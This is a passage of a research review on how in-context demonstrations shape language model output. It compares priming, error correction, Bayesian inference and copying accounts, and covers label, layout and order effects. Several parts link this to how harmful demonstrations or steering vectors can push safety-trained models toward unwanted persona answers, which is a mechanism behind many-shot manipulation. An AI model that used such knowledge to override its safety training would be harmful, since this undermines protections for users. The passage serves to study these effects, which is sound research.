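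So far, the basic priming effect is the human result that language models reproduce best. It appears in fixed sentences, in generated text and between languages. Models also show a boost from a repeated verb and a stronger influence of surprising primes, the latter mainly in fixed sentences. They differ from people in their sensitivity to small words. In GPT2-large, a 2019 model, dative priming also faded faster than in people and weakened more when the sentences were nonsense. Those two differences have been found only in that model. Newer models handle long prompts far better, so priming may well last longer in them.

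The evidence is narrow in other ways too. Jumelet and colleagues and Pucci and colleagues studied only English datives. Almost all the sentences came from templates with a small vocabulary, and the largest model had nine billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind the leading chatbots. The experiment on generated text used only base models. Jumelet and colleagues did include instruction-tuned models, but too few to tell whether the extra training changes priming. This is probably the most important gap for the question of harmful answers, because that training produces refusals. All the primes were also bare sentences in running text rather than requests with answers, the form that most demonstrations take.

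## Whether models learn from context by correcting errors

A language model's weights stay fixed while it processes a prompt, but it could still learn from prediction errors, as people do in the theory of Chang, Dell and Bock. The learning would have to happen in its activations, the temporary numbers it computes from the text. If models do learn this way, there is reason to expect surprising demonstrations to have the most influence, including harmful ones shown to a safety-trained model.

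Researchers proposed that models learn from context by correcting errors before anyone tested the idea with priming. Training normally uses gradient descent, which works out how each weight contributed to the prediction error and changes that weight slightly to reduce the error. Several groups showed that a transformer with suitable weights can process the examples in its prompt as if gradient descent had trained it on them, but they chose those weights by hand or trained the model specifically for such tasks. Lingfeng Shen and two colleagues compared in-context learning with gradient descent in models trained on ordinary text and found inconsistencies between the two.

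### A test borrowed from psychology

Zhou, Frank and McCoy (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?*, used the inverse frequency effect to test whether ordinary models correct errors as they process a prompt. If they do, a prime should shift a model more when the prime's verb usually takes the other structure.

They adapted the dative sentences in PRIME-LM and used 22 verbs in the primes. For each verb, they measured the model's preference as the probability of the PO version divided by the combined probability of both versions. They then made 92,400 pairs of primes and targets with no words in common, and plotted the PO share of the targets against the preference of the prime's verb.

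Error correction predicts that the more a prime's verb prefers the prepositional-object (PO) structure, the lower the PO share will be afterward, whether the prime is a PO or a double-object (DO) sentence. A PO prime is less surprising if its verb prefers PO, so it should raise the PO share less. A DO prime with the same verb is more surprising, so it should lower the PO share more.

In the first of the experiment's two versions, Zhou and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2 model on a single prime ten times, then tested it on the target without the prime. Gradient descent certainly corrects errors, so this version checked whether the method could detect error correction. Both lines fell, but only the one for DO primes was clearly different from flat. The test therefore isn't very sensitive, and a flat line elsewhere is weak evidence against error correction.

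In the second version, the weights stayed fixed and the prime came before the target. The table gives the slopes for some of the models. A slope of −0.078 means the PO share would be 7.8 percentage points lower after a verb that always takes PO than after one that never does.

| Model | Slope after PO primes | Slope after DO primes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.011 | −0.007 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.011 | −0.037 |
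| Llama 2 7B | −0.020 | −0.086 (significant) |
| Llama 2 13B | −0.059 (significant) | −0.099 (significant) |
| GPT-3 (davinci-002) | −0.078 (significant) | −0.078 (significant) |

These figures come from sentences in which the recipient is a pronoun, as in "A girl bought him a coffee". With nouns as recipients, the Llama and GPT-3 slopes were also negative, but they were significant only for DO primes in the two largest models. Zhou and colleagues suggest that models handle the pronoun sentences better because such sentences are more common in training text. (The paper's "95%" confidence intervals are as wide as 99% intervals should be, given its standard errors, so the evidence is somewhat stronger than they make it look.)

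Zhou and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is error-driven, at least in this case, and more so in larger models. The data better support a difference between GPT-2 and the later models than a steady increase with size. GPT-3 is by far the largest model, but its two slopes are on average no steeper than those for Llama 2 13B. The three model families also differ in their training text as well as their size.

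### How much of the priming depends on surprise?

For a rough estimate, we can use the toy rule from the discussion of cumulative priming, in which a prime changes the PO share by a learning rate times the error. The error is 1 minus the verb's PO preference after a PO prime, and 0 minus that preference after a DO prime. Both lines should then fall with a slope equal in size to the learning rate, and the distance between them should be the same size.

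In GPT-3, the lines fall by 7.8 points but are 18 points apart. By this simple rule, error correction would account for less than half of the difference between PO and DO primes, and the rest would be priming that does not depend on surprise. The true share could be larger, because errors in measuring verb preference flatten the lines. But even in the model with the most consistent result, a prime seems to have a considerable effect whether or not it is surprising.

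The inference from surprise to error correction is also open to question. Zhou and colleagues assume that only error-driven learning can produce the inverse frequency effect, but the activation model in Reitter, Keller and Moore's *A Computational Cognitive Model of Syntactic Priming* produces it too. However, a simple version of that model can't explain an effect of verb preference, which is what Zhou and colleagues measured.

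A more elaborate activation model might explain why surprising primes have stronger effects. Yang, Karmol and Stocco (2021), in *Core Cognitive Mechanisms Underlying Syntactic Priming*, gave people ungrammatical primes and compared their choices with three computer models. In the model that matched best, an unexpected sentence needs extra processing, so it receives more attention and activation, which strengthens priming. If something similar happens in a transformer, surprising primes could have more influence without any equivalent of gradient descent.

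### Looking for the error inside the model

Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, looked for the error signal itself in three Llama models. They used steering vectors, lists of numbers added to a model's activations to change its output.

Each vector came from ten sequences of sentences with the same verb and structure, for example DO sentences with "gave". The researchers averaged the activations at the verb of each sequence's last sentence, where the model begins to favour one structure or the other. They then added the vector at the verb of a new sentence that had no prime before it. They made 50 vectors for each of the 44 combinations of verb and structure.

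In Llama-2-13B, which has 40 layers, vectors from layer 10 did not reliably favour the structure they came from, but vectors from layer 15 onward did for every verb. Those from PO sentences made PO more likely and those from DO sentences made it less likely, so a vector can reproduce basic priming without the prime.

The next experiment changed the verb preference encoded in the vectors. Zhou and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted a verb's preference from its vector, then used it to find the direction in which to move the vector. Before the change, vectors from verbs that prefer PO made PO more likely than vectors from verbs that prefer DO. Replacing each preference with its opposite, such as 80% with 20%, reversed this difference. Giving every verb the same extreme preference almost eliminated the differences between verbs. The encoded preference therefore affects which structure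 the model favours.

But the original relation is the opposite of what error correction predicts. A verb that prefers PO makes a later PO sentence less likely in the larger models when a real prime is in the prompt, as the falling lines show, but more likely when a vector is injected instead.

Zhou and colleagues therefore looked for the error in the vectors. They defined it as the verb's PO preference minus 1 for a PO prime, or minus 0 for a DO prime. If a verb takes PO 80% of the time, the error is −0.2 after a PO prime and 0.8 after a DO prime. A regression predicted these values for verbs it had not been fitted on, with a rank correlation of up to 0.91. From layer 15 onward, changing the encoded error also shifted the model's preference as error correction predicts. Yet the unedited vectors did not give surprising primes more influence. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the vectors contain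 an error signal, but simply adding them does not reproduce error-driven priming.

The positive half of this result is weaker than it sounds. The error is the difference between the verb's preference and the prime's structure, so a vector that encodes both linearly also encodes their difference, even if the model never computes it. The effect of editing is better evidence, but a large change in the encoded error may largely turn a DO vector into a PO vector. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that information about structure partly dominates their error measure.

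The negative half of the result could come from how Zhou and colleagues made the vectors. The last sentence in each sequence had the same verb as the primes before it, so a vector from "gave" sentences also represents "gave" itself. Adding that vector at "sent" may make the model treat "sent" a little like "gave", including the bias of "gave" toward DO. This could produce the rising line on its own and hide an inverse frequency effect. Subtracting the activations for the same verb without any primes would help control for this. They limit their claim to vectors made by this procedure and suggest that the error may appear later in the sentence, when the structure becomes clear.

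They also suggest that the missing part may resemble a change in weights. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved that adding context to a prompt affects a transformer block in the same way as omitting the context and making a small, simple change to some of the block's weights. For example, if a weight of 2 multiplies an input of 3, the output is 6. If context raises the input to 4, the output is 8, and a weight of 8/3 would have given the same output from the original input. This equivalence doesn't settle the matter, because one can always describe the effect of context as a change in weights, whether or not the change corrects an error.

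### Copying and task vectors

Other accounts of in-context learning need no error signal. The simplest is copying. A transformer contains many attention heads, components that pick out earlier tokens and pass information from them to the current one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes induction heads, which complete repeated sequences. If "Amara Lindqvist" appears early in a prompt and "Amara" appears again, an induction head finds the token that followed the first "Amara" and makes the model more likely to output it next. This works even for sequences that were not in the training data.

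The paper also claims that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning in general. Literal copying could explain why repeated words strengthen priming so much in models. The heads could explain priming between sentences with no words in common only if they also match more abstract patterns, such as one verb of giving with another.

In another account, the model condenses the examples into a compact representation of the task, called a task vector or function vector. For example, certain attention heads may produce a vector for "give the opposite" after "hot: cold; tall: short". Adding this vector while the model processes "fast:" alone can make it answer "slow". The vectors that Zhou and colleagues took from primes are of this kind, with "use this structure again" as the task. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that some of the heads involved look like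 induction heads, while others don't complete repeated random sequences.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They disabled heads by replacing each head's output with an average, then tested the models on 19 tasks with ten worked examples each. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads reduced accuracy little more than disabling random heads, as long as the main function-vector heads stayed intact. Disabling function-vector heads reduced accuracy considerably, even when the main induction heads stayed intact.

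Earlier studies credited induction heads with in-context learning partly because they measured it differently, by how much prediction improves between the 50th and 500th token of a text. Induction heads do matter more than function-vector heads for that measure. The two kinds are also related, since many function-vector heads behave like induction heads early in training. Yin and Steinhardt's tasks had short, definite answers, such as a word's opposite, so their results don't show which heads produce structural priming. Structural priming might be more like general text prediction than like those tasks.

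### Inference about what produced the text

The third alternative is that the model uses examples as evidence about what kind of text it is continuing. Its training text came from many kinds of writers and tasks. In Bayesian terms, the model starts with a prior probability for each kind, and each example raises the probability of the kinds that fit it well.

Sang Michael Xie and colleagues gave this idea theoretical support by showing that an ideal predictor can learn from context in this way if its training text comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models, simple systems that generate text by moving between unseen states. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the result depends on specific assumptions and does not cover arbitrary prompts.

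In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a formula for real models. They gave instruction-tuned models up to 128 examples answered as a persona, such as a psychopath or a person who thinks life has no meaning, and then asked the models whether they would say certain statements. "Yes" fitted the persona for half of the statements and "no" for the other half, so copying the most common answer would not have been enough to match the persona.

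The formula gives the log odds of an answer that fits the persona:

log odds = b + γN^(1−α) + am.

Here b is the starting log odds, N is the number of examples, and γ is the strength of the evidence they supply. The exponent 1 − α makes later examples count for less. The last term is the effect of a steering vector, which on this account changes the prior. In that term, m is how much of the vector the researchers add, and a is how strongly the model responds to it.

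Suppose b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5 (invented values), with no steering. The probability of the persona's answer is then 1.8% without examples, 4.7% after one, 12% after four, 50% after 16, 88% after 36 and 98% after 64, which traces an S-shaped curve. If steering adds 2 to the log odds, the probability reaches 50% after four examples instead of 16, so a small intervention can make a seemingly harmless number of examples effective.

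The formula closely predicted how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct behaved at steering strengths left out of the fitting, with a correlation of 0.98 averaged over five personas. Bigelow and colleagues got similar results for two other models of about the same size. But they fitted four parameters to average answers to yes-or-no questions, and each persona had only one alternative. Steering had no clear effect in some other models they tried.

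A close fit doesn't show that the models perform Bayesian inference. In the plain Bayesian version of the formula, each example adds the same amount to the log odds. Bigelow and colleagues discounted later examples because earlier studies had found that models improve more slowly than this. Also, any mechanism that steadily raises the log odds would produce a similar S-shape, as the log-odds version of the toy rule does.

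### Where the accounts disagree

The following predictions assume a simple version of each account. A more flexible version could accommodate most results.

| Account | Repeated wording | More examples | Surprising examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error correction | Helps if the model learns about particular words | Steps shrink as the pattern becomes expected | Larger effect |
| Literal copying | Essential | More places to copy from | No direct effect |
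| Task vector | Not needed | Clearer vector, but no particular curve | No extra effect if the model only averages the examples |
| Bayesian inference | Helps if it favours one possibility over others | S-shaped curve if the behaviour starts out rare | Larger effect if they distinguish between possibilities |

Varying whether sentences share words mainly tests for literal copying. Priming persists without shared words, which counts against copying as the full explanation. Sharing a verb strengthens priming, but this fits several accounts. A model could learn about the verb by correcting an error, or infer that the writer uses the verb in a certain way.

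The effect of adding examples is more informative when experimenters measure it in odds. In the log-odds toy rule, the first three examples of a behaviour that starts at 1% multiply its odds by about 1.56, 1.56 and 1.55, because the behaviour remains surprising throughout. In the formula of Bigelow and colleagues, with the invented values, they multiply the odds by 2.7, 1.5 and 1.4. A steep early decline in these multipliers would count against both the simple error rule and plain Bayesian inference, which predicts equal steps when every example is equally strong evidence.

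The effect of surprise can't distinguish error correction from Bayesian inference, although Zhou and colleagues' argument relies on it to do so. Suppose a text comes from one of two kinds of writer, one who doubles the usual odds of PO for every verb and one who halves them. With a verb that normally takes PO 20% of the time, the first writer uses PO in 33% of cases and the second in 11%, so a PO sentence is three times as likely to come from the first writer. With a verb that normally takes PO 80% of the time, the rates are 89% and 67%, so a PO sentence is only 1.3 times as likely to come from the first writer. The more surprising PO sentence is much stronger evidence about the writer, so it should increase later PO use more. Bayesian inference can therefore produce, without any error correction, the pattern that Zhou and colleagues found.

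Tan, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning*, make the general argument for classification tasks, in which a model assigns labels to texts. They added new examples to a fixed set of demonstrations and measured how much each one shifted the model towards a label. The shift was larger when the model had given the example's label a low probability. They had predicted this from Bayesian inference, though they note that the prediction doesn't strictly follow in every case. So two research groups found much the same pattern and used it to support different accounts.

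Psychologists face a similar problem. *A hierarchical Bayesian model for syntactic priming* (2024) applies Bayesian inference to human priming. *Cross-linguistic syntactic priming as rational expectation for syntactic repetition* (Xu and Zeng, 2024) tested a related idea with Chinese students of English. Two groups read the same number of sentences with a certain structure, one in adjacent pairs and the other spread out. The group that read them in pairs later showed more priming between the two languages. Xu and Zeng argue that people learn how often structures repeat in close succession, and that a simple learning or activation account would predict equal priming for both groups. Varying the spacing of demonstrations in a prompt while keeping their number constant would be a similar test for models.

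A better way to separate the accounts is to vary what an example reveals while keeping its surprisal constant. An experimenter could write a dialogue in which one character says a PO sentence with a verb that usually takes DO, and then either the same character or another one begins the target sentence. The prime is equally surprising in both cases, so simple error correction predicts equal priming. Inference about the speaker predicts more priming when the same character continues, because the prime is better evidence of that character's habits than of another's.

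### What remains of an abandoned reading

Garden-path sentences, which initially mislead readers about their structure, can at least separate leftover activation from error-sensitive adaptation. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", most readers first think the man hunted the deer, then have to give up that reading at "ran". If activation lingers, the abandoned reading should still prime later sentences, whereas learning from the error should strengthen the correct reading instead.

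*Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) found that, after a garden-path sentence, open models with up to 70 billion parameters were more likely to treat "the baby" as the object in a fragment such as "While the nurse washed the baby". Control sentences accounted for the missing comma and the choice of verb. The remaining effect, which Ding calls the residue, roughly doubled the odds of the object reading on average. This was about three quarters of the effect of a sentence in which the noun really was the object. The residue was larger when the model had predicted an object more strongly.

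The second effect, adaptation, appeared mainly in how well the models predicted the next garden-path sentence. In 21 of 22 models, the more surprising the turn in the first sentence, the less the model expected an object in the second. To test whether surprise was the cause, Ding kept the beginning of the sentence the same and varied the rest. More surprising continuations again led to more adaptation in three models, but not in two others that had not shown this relation before.

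The two effects also came from different parts of the prompt. When Ding replaced the activations for "the deer" with those from a version with a comma after "hunted", about 37% of the residue remained on average, and almost none remained in the two largest models tested this way. Replacing the activations for "ran into the woods" left the residue intact.

This is good evidence that error correction alone doesn't explain priming in models. It also fits the estimate from GPT-3 that a large part of priming doesn't depend on surprise. But it doesn't show whether the adaptation comes from error correction or Bayesian inference, because a surprising turn is also stronger evidence that the writer produces such sentences. Some models did continue in that style, with up to 29% of their completions after a garden-path prime being new garden-path sentences without a comma, compared with at most 2.4%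 after the version with a comma.

Ding also tested explicit corrections, such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." In eight of nine models, the odds of later predicting the old value were still about 2 to 10 times those in a control where Thursday was the day of a different event. In the models Ding tested, a token's activations depend only on that token and the text before it, so a later correction can't change the activations of the original statement.

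The same should apply to warnings on demonstrations. A warning can only affect how the model represents text that comes after it. If much of a bad example's influence comes from how the model represents the example itself, the same warning should work better before the example than after it. Ding's corrections concerned facts such as dates, so this may not hold for harmful answers.

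## How the layout, labels and order of demonstrations affect ordinary tasks

Researchers have mainly studied demonstrations on harmless tasks, such as deciding whether a review is positive. These tasks have known answers and give a model no reason to refuse, so researchers can change one part of a demonstration at a time and measure its effect.

### One prompt in three versions

Suppose a prompt contains two labelled restaurant reviews and ends with "Review: The owner welcomed us. Sentiment:". The table shows the two demonstrations, then three versions of them that each change one thing. The unlabelled review stays the same.

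| Version | First demonstration | Second demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Review: The waiter ignored us. Sentiment: negative | Review: The chef delighted us. Sentiment: positive |
| New layout | REVIEW - The waiter ignored us. SENTIMENT - negative | REVIEW - The chef delighted us. SENTIMENT - positive |
| New labels | Review: The waiter ignored us. Sentiment: positive | Review: The chef delighted us. Sentiment: negative |
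| New wording | Review: We were ignored by the waiter. Sentiment: negative | Review: We were delighted by the chef. Sentiment: positive |

Structural priming in the strict sense makes a prediction only about the new wording. If the model wrote its own review, it should use the passive more often than after the original version. Its choice between "positive" and "negative" should stay the same, because a one-word label has no sentence structure to repeat. By analogy, a model that has seen the new layout should be more likely to write capitals and hyphens itself. Priming predicts nothing about the new labels unless we stretch it to cover learning which label goes with which kind of review, a little like how Kaschak's students learned which verbs went with which structures.

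A simpler account, task identification, is that the model can already judge reviews, and the demonstrations only identify the task and limit the answer to one of two words.

### Random labels

The best-known evidence for task identification comes from Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They gave six models, from GPT-2 Large to GPT-3, 16 demonstrations per prompt and replaced the correct labels with random ones. They tested each model with a "direct" method, which picks the label that is most probable after the text, and a "channel" method, which picks the label that makes the text most probable. Across 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, random labels usually lowered scores by 0 to 5 points. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice, and the models still did much better than with no demonstrations.

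Min and colleagues then changed the other parts of the demonstrations on nine of the datasets. Replacing the example texts with random sentences from elsewhere cost 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words cost 5 to 16 points with the direct method but at most 2 with the channel method, which doesn't have to produce a label. Removing the pairing altogether, by listing only texts or only labels, left the models about as bad as with no demonstrations, or worse. In one model, random sentences paired with random labels from the right set preserved 95% of the benefit of real demonstrations in classification. (This was MetaICL, a version of GPT-2 Large with extra training on prompts full of demonstrations, which seems to have taught it to rely on their format.)

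These results fit the idea that form carries over even when content is wrong, as it did when Ivanova's participants reused the structure of nonsensical sentences. But task identification explains the results equally well. The two accounts make different predictions when an instruction already states the task, the permitted labels and the layout. Demonstrations should then add very little if they only identify the task, but a tendency to repeat their form should remain. Testing this would require measuring the form of the answers separately from their accuracy. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) did this for models that process audio and found that shuffling the labels did not change how often answers had the right format.

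The finding about random labels is also narrow. It shows that a model can do without correct pairings, but not that it ignores them. With two possible labels, about half of the random ones are correct, so the demonstrations give no consistent evidence for any rule and the model can fall back on what it already knows. Some models barely beat guessing on many of the classification tasks even with correct labels, so random labels could hardly lower their scores. Averages also hide large differences. Random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points on a set of financial news sentences.

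Min and colleagues also tried labels that were always wrong. These preserved at least 92% of the benefit in three of four set-ups, but in the fourth, GPT-J lost nearly 10 points. Two of the four set-ups were multiple-choice tasks, where wrong answers don't form a new rule because every question has its own options. In a two-way classification, however, labels that are always wrong follow a consistent rule. Model size also turned out to matter, and the two models in this test were small, with 0.8 and 6 billion parameters.

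### Flipped labels

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed an increasing share of the demonstration labels on six tasks with two possible answers. Each prompt had 32 demonstrations, 16 per label. Small models gave much the same answers whatever the labels, but large ones followed the reversed labels. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with all labels reversed, so it gave the reversed answer 77.5% of the time.

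Repeating labels can't explain an accuracy of 22.5%, because the two labels were equally common and a model that repeated them without regard to the text would have been right about half the time. The model must have connected kinds of text with labels. In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which have no connection to the task. Large models lost little accuracy, while small ones lost a lot. Task identification in its simple form doesn't explain the large models' accuracy either, because nothing a model learned in training links "foo" to negative.

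Later work mostly agrees. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023), flipped labels usually made LLaMA and Falcon models significantly less accurate. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that two small models with other architectures gained little from correct labels but did much worse when every label was wrong. Bigelow and colleagues applied their belief-updating formula to flipped labels in financial news, and it predicted a model's behaviour well (a correlation of 0.96 on held-out data). The model needed many more examples to adopt the flipped labels than a persona. They attribute this to the model starting with a stronger belief about what "positive" means than about who was answering.

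Further training can strengthen a model's tendency to keep the usual meaning of a label. With reversed labels, the base model PaLM fell to as low as 31% accuracy, while its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM, did no worse than guessing. Flan-PaLM could still learn a new rule, since it did better than PaLM when the labels were "foo" and "bar". Not all instruction tuning makes models resist reversed labels, because text-davinci-002 was also instruction-tuned and readily reversed its answers.

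In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested demonstrations against written instructions. In one task, instruction-tuned models sorted reports of political violence in Pakistan into 12 categories, using a written definition of each category and, as demonstrations, the 20 most similar labelled reports. The researchers swapped the labels "assassination" and "terrorism" in the definitions, the demonstrations or both, and scored the answers by weighted F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

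| Definitions | Demonstrations | Rule used for scoring | Llama-3.3-70B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Original | 0.81 |
| Original | Swapped | Original | 0.43 |
| Swapped | Original | Swapped | 0.39 |
| Swapped | Swapped | Swapped | 0.79 |

In the second row, the original labels fit both the definitions and the ordinary meaning of the words, but the demonstrations still largely overrode them. In a more drastic test, Mishra and colleagues gave every definition a new label. When the demonstrations kept their old labels, Mistral-7B almost never applied the new definitions, scoring about 0.02. Relabelling the demonstrations to match raised its scores to between 0.49 and 0.70, depending on the task.

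Part of this influence may be simple copying. On average, about three quarters of the retrieved reports had the same label. Picking the most common label among them, without using a language model, achieved around 90% of the improvement that demonstrations gave Mistral-7B. Randomly chosen demonstrations lowered both models' scores. To separate copying from learning a rule, an experimenter could use equal numbers of each label and leave out demonstrations that closely resemble the new text. Without similar texts to copy labels from, only a model that had learned the swapped rule would still apply it.

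### Spaces, colons and capital letters

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) found that the layout of demonstrations could matter a great deal, even though it carries no information about the right answer and so should matter less than the labels. They used a small grammar to generate equivalent layouts by changing separators, spacing, capitals and the numbering of options, such as replacing "Passage:" with "PASSAGE" and a line break. They applied ten random layouts to each of 53 tasks and kept the demonstrations and their order fixed.

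The median gap in accuracy between the best and worst layouts was 7.5 points across models and numbers of demonstrations. The largest gap was 76 points, on a task given to LLaMA-2-13B. The gap persisted with larger models, more demonstrations and instruction tuning. A layout that suited one model often did not suit another. When one layout beat another by at least two points on either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B, there was a 14% chance that the second layout would beat the first by at least two points on the other model.

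Priming predicts that a model will repeat the layout it has seen, but not that colons will make it more accurate than tabs. Sclar and colleagues always gave the final question the same layout as the demonstrations. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) also changes separators in the demonstrations and the question together. A better test would use two layouts for the demonstrations and the same two for the question, in all four combinations. If repetition of form matters, models should do best when the layouts match, whichever layout is used. If one layout is simply more familiar from training, models should do better wherever it appears.

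Tokenization is also a mundane explanation for some effects of spacing. *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) points out that an extra space or line break at the end of a prompt can change how the text divides into tokens. The model then receives a different and perhaps unusual sequence, although a person would hardly notice the change.

### Is the sensitivity real?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from the way researchers score answers. A common method compares the probabilities the model assigns to the permitted answers, such as "A" and "B". If a prompt makes the model likely to begin with "The correct answer is", those probabilities are a poor guide to which option it would eventually choose. Other methods search the written answer for an exact string and miss correct answers that are worded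 differently.

Hua and colleagues tested seven models with 12 prompt templates per task. They scored the answers in the usual way and also had a second language model judge whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. On a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under the usual scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The ranking of the four open models also became much more stable. This is a serious problem for the older results of Sclar and colleagues, who mostly compared the probabilities of the permitted answers. But the two studies aren't directly comparable, because Hua and colleagues varied the wording of instructions and the form of options, not the layout of demonstrations. Demonstrations show the model what an answer should look like, which may prevent many scoring errors.

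Individual answers can also change while the average stays stable. Hua and colleagues had people check answers from two of the models. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either correct under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12. For the other 27%, correctness depended on the template. The changes largely cancelled out in the average, but the template can still determine whether a user who asks a single question gets a correct answer.

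The scoring error may be the very effect that priming researchers want to measure. A template that makes a model write "The correct answer is the second one" instead of "B" changes the answer's form but not its content, as structural priming does to a sentence. Studies of demonstrations therefore need to score the content and form of answers separately. This also applies to harmful answers, which an automatic scorer could misclassify because of a changed opening phrase.

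Some effects of layout on content do seem to remain when measured more carefully. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) compared ways of wrapping the same question in prompts of similar length, and some wrappers raised accuracy even when the software could read nearly all the answers. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026), two small models that always miscounted repeated words counted them correctly once commas replaced the spaces. But *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (2026) found no notable difference between commas, semicolons and vertical bars in lists.

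In recent, larger models, the average effect of formatting is small. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) tested five ways of marking the segments of a prompt on 15 tasks. The best and worst formats differed in average score by 2.6 points for Gemma-4-31B and 3.7 for Qwen-3.6-27B. Averaging over many tasks should make these gaps smaller than the single-task gaps that Sclar and colleagues reported. Still, the recent measurements give no evidence that punctuation regularly determines whether a current model succeeds.

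### Order

Reordering demonstrations can change a model's accuracy even when their wording stays the same. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested all 24 orders of four labelled reviews on versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3. With some orders, a model classified more than 85% of new reviews correctly, and with others it did little better than guessing. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with the largest GPT-2 but 51.6% with the next largest. The largest GPT-3's accuracy varied far less across orders on reviews, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, but the standard deviation was still 7.3 points on a task that separated subjective from objective sentences.

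Order still matters in newer models, though much less. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, tested 15 models on ten sets of demonstrations, each in ten orders. The standard deviation of accuracy averaged 2.0 points across orders of the same set and 2.3 points across different sets. For GPT-5-nano, it was 2.3 across orders and 2.0 across sets. Running the same prompt several times would show how much of this is random variation between runs. The best order for one set of mathematics problems was no better than average on another, so there seems to be no order that works well in general.

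The accounts of in-context learning make different predictions about order. Under plain Bayesian inference, the order of independent examples shouldn't matter. Error correction gives recent examples more weight. For example, under the toy rule from the discussion of cumulative priming, if the probability of "positive" starts at 50%, it ends at 48% after two positive reviews followed by two negative ones, and at 52% after the reverse order. Studies of human priming also suggest that the most recent example has an advantage, particularly if it shares words with the new request.

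Lu and colleagues found that bad orders usually made a model choose one label far too often. The model could have been repeating a recent label, but they compared orders by accuracy, which can't show this. A push towards "positive" raises the accuracy of a model biased towards "negative" and lowers that of a model with the opposite bias, so the same recency effect could make an order good for one model and bad for another. The right measure is the share of "positive" answers after each order. If the last label has extra influence, that share should be higher in every model when the positive examples come last.

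### When the preceding sentences are ungrammatical

*Language model acceptability judgements are not always robust to context* (Sinha, Gauthier and colleagues, 2023) is the study closest to structural priming, although it contains no tasks or labels. The researchers used pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The researchers put up to about 1,000 tokens of other sentences in front of both sentences in a pair and measured how the pass rate changed. They tested the smallest GPT-2 and five models from Meta's OPT family, with up to 6.7 billion parameters.

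The preceding sentences tested either the same grammatical point as the pair or a different one, and were either all grammatical or all ungrammatical. A control condition used text from Wikipedia. The table gives the approximate effects of long contexts on the larger of the two main grammar tests, which covers 67 types of sentence pair.

| Preceding sentences | Change in pass rate |
|---|---|
| Grammatical, same point | Up by 15 points or more |
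| Grammatical, different point | Up by 5 points at most |
| Ungrammatical, same point | Down by 50 to 80 points |
| Ungrammatical, different point | Down by 20 points at most |
| Wikipedia | No significant change |

After enough sentences with the same mistake, the models strongly preferred the mistake. Ungrammatical sentences hurt the largest model most. The effects grew with the length of the context, except with Wikipedia text, so length alone isn't the cause. A longer context contains more examples, so the growth looks like cumulative priming.

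Priming predicts most of this pattern, including the greater influence of sentences with the same structure. It may also predict that mistakes influence the model more than correct sentences do, because mistakes are more surprising. But a model that already passes most of the time has little room to improve, so only a comparison of log odds would show whether mistakes really have more influence.

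Repeated words are not the main cause. In the study's 2022 preprint, the effect of one type of sentence on another correlated only weakly with the words they shared (0.18) and with a rough measure of shared grammatical relations (0.11). Sinha and colleagues also added phrases like "First and foremost" to the preceding sentences, or placed those sentences inside a quotation. This moved the important words but left the construction intact. The effects shrank only slightly, so the models were evidently not just matching a fixed template.

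A rival explanation is that the model infers what kind of document it is reading. A page of sentences with the same agreement error looks like a list of errors, so the model continues it with another. Comparing an unbroken list of the faulty sentences with a version that scatters them through ordinary Wikipedia text would help to separate the two explanations, provided the number of faulty sentences and their distances from the test pair stay the same. Structural priming should survive the scattering fairly well, since in people it survives unrelated sentences, but the scattered version should look much less like a list of errors.

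Another result suggests that models respond to the content of the sentences in their context as well as the grammar. Sinha and colleagues repeated the experiment with pairs in which one sentence expresses a social stereotype and the other expresses it less strongly or not at all. The results were largely the same: stereotyped sentences in the context made the models favour the more stereotyped sentence in the next pair. Both sentences in such a pair usually have the same structure, so structural priming can't explain the preference.

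## The same harmful answers shown as examples and as documents

The demonstrations discussed so far were mostly about harmless subjects such as reviews and grammar. Other researchers have filled prompts with bad advice on one subject and then asked the model about another. One group also kept the bad advice the same and changed only how the prompt presented it, so their study is the most direct evidence on whether format affects behaviour.

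### Bad advice that spreads

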